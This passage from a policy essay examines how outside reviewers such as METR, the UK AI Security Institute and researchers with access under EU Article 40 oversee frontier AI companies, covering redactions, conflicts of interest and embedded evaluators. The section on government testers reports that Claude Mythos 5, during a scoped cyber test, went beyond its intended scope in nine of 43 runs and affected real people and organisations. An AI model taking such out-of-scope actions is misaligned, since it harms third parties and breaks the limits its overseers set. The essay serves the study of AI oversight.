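METR needed that right for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

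The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One difference between the public and private texts shows how much a summary can hide. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential text, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

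Both versions can be true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only the public version could have assumed the margin was comfortable, while the private version showed the company almost exactly at the threshold. An official who received only a summary could have made the same mistake.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed to redact so much because, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, safety and business reasons favour the same redactions. A reviewer who has read the full text can at least assess the redactions, as METR (2026) did against four criteria in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Redactions could also have an expiry date, because a training method that would help a competitor this month will probably be of little use in two years.

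### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms. METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't do this work unless companies give it access.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies could leave the study without a public announcement, but METR sent them the draft as notice, not for their approval.

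Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR fails on independence, staffing and authority. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated employees of a company would normally have to withdraw from auditing it.

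Gyges is right that METR wouldn't meet the accounting standard, and METR has previously denied claiming to be an auditor. But few people understand these models well enough to review them, and many of them know each other. A strict rule against social ties might leave only reviewers who could miss the important problems. It would be more practical to publish the ties and keep anyone with a close tie off the relevant review.

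Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. An evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The new arrangement is in slight tension with operational independence, because the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Accenture, another evaluator, has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it is also a business partner that helps customers adopt Claude.

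The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for the audits that the largest online platforms must undergo and pay for every year. The platform still chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result.

### Whether a reviewer knows enough

An independent review is of little use if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors use settled methods to check standardised claims, but AI companies make few such claims about loss of control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because the field must be able to examine judgments about risk before it can develop standards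 from them.

METR's November assessment supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Other specialists might have interpreted it better, or at least differently. EconoTimes reported a related comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

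Some of the evidence has to stay private, though, and every reviewer who holds a copy becomes a target. Sharing it with more reviewers would give the public more independent opinions but also increase the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case but treated both as near-misses.

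### After a disagreement

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic once in 2026, when its original review (METR, 2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account. In May, METR published both reviews with an appendix on their differences, so readers could see how the planned changes had affected its assessment.

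This is a good way to handle a dispute over wording but a weak way to handle one over whether a model is safe, because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months by then and METR had no power to withdraw it. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit is not fully positive has a month to set out what it will change or to justify refusing. A similar duty would have obliged Anthropic to answer METR's October criticism point by point without giving METR control over releases.

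### Whether the reviewed system is the one in use

METR's October 20 conclusion applied to Anthropic's models as they stood in July. Claude Fable 5.1 had come out since, so many customers were already using a newer model. METR had also only read about the systems, not examined them, and couldn't confirm that the safeguards in the document were the ones in operation.

A reviewer could narrow this gap by naming the exact versions the review covered, with a hash of the weights and a record of the prompts, filters and settings. The company could then state publicly which later changes it considers too small to need another review, and a reviewer could check a sample of them.

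Evaluators with employee-like access are better able to verify deployment facts, such as whether Anthropic steers its models while they run. But METR's published reviews concern catastrophic risk and don't establish whether the nurse is notified every time a filter sends her question to a weaker model. Someone would have to ask a reviewer to check that separately.

### Government testers

Public institutes can operate without an AI company's goodwill, though they may need it for early access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute has relied mainly on companies' cooperation, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access.

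AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 show that a government tester can publish uncomfortable findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on August 4. On October 23, Anthropic released its own analysis alongside another independent report.

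AISI had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally available models such as Fable 5. This was a sensible way to find out what the underlying model might do, but the result doesn't show how often Fable's customers would see such behaviour. AISI had also deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does by default in these tests. Outside testers can cause harm too, so they need to account for their own methods as well as the company's.

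### Vetted researchers and uninvited ones

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides which researchers qualify for data access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose another way of providing the data.

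The Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as one of these. A similar rule for AI services would work well for several questions that companies have an interest in not answering. For example, a medical researcher could ask how often a biology filter had flagged questions about drug doses, without seeing the filter's rules.

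| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 20 review | Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's November 5 assessment | Anthropic | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | The institute tests under its government mandate | The model, with some safeguards off | AISI published its own report |
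| Article 40 | A national regulator | Data named in an approved request | Researchers must publish, while protecting confidential data |

Article 40 works best for questions a researcher can specify in advance. An evaluator inside the company can pursue something unexpected, such as a document that contradicts what a manager said.

Other researchers test public products without anyone's permission, and may lose their accounts or be sued. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, a body to pass the reports to every affected company, and a legal *safe harbour*, which is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Signatories of the EU Code make a similar promise to independent evaluators who act in good faith. A company's promise protects researchers less than a law would, because it doesn't bind prosecutors or other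 companies. But the company gives up very little by making it, and these researchers don't need any confidential information.

Confidential reviews need a different kind of standard, one that rates how much assurance they provide. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, from time-limited examinations to continuous checks that would withstand deliberate deception. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), its first review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, offers little protection against deception. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts but had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Labeling the review with its level of assurance would let readers see this limitation at a glance.

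### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside teams continuing, employee-like access so that they could verify safety commitments and report incidents. He compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed requiring them by law, as one of five principles for legislation and separate from testing and auditing. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

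In September, Gyges had objected to the comparison with banks because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection is convincing against a voluntary scheme but much weaker against a law that stops companies from removing evaluators who displease them. Embedded staff can also grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside, which is a reason to rotate them and have a regulator appoint them.

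Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The November proposal partly addresses his concern because Congress would make the rules, but Anthropic would still have an interest in their wording. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

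Amodei's motives matter less if the law leaves companies with little discretion. Anthropic currently decides who may review it, what they may see and which findings to redact, and it could offer less next year. A statute could guarantee access to records, forbid vetoes, send disputed redactions to a regulator and require a public reply to criticism. It would also apply to companies that, unlike Anthropic, never wanted a reviewer.
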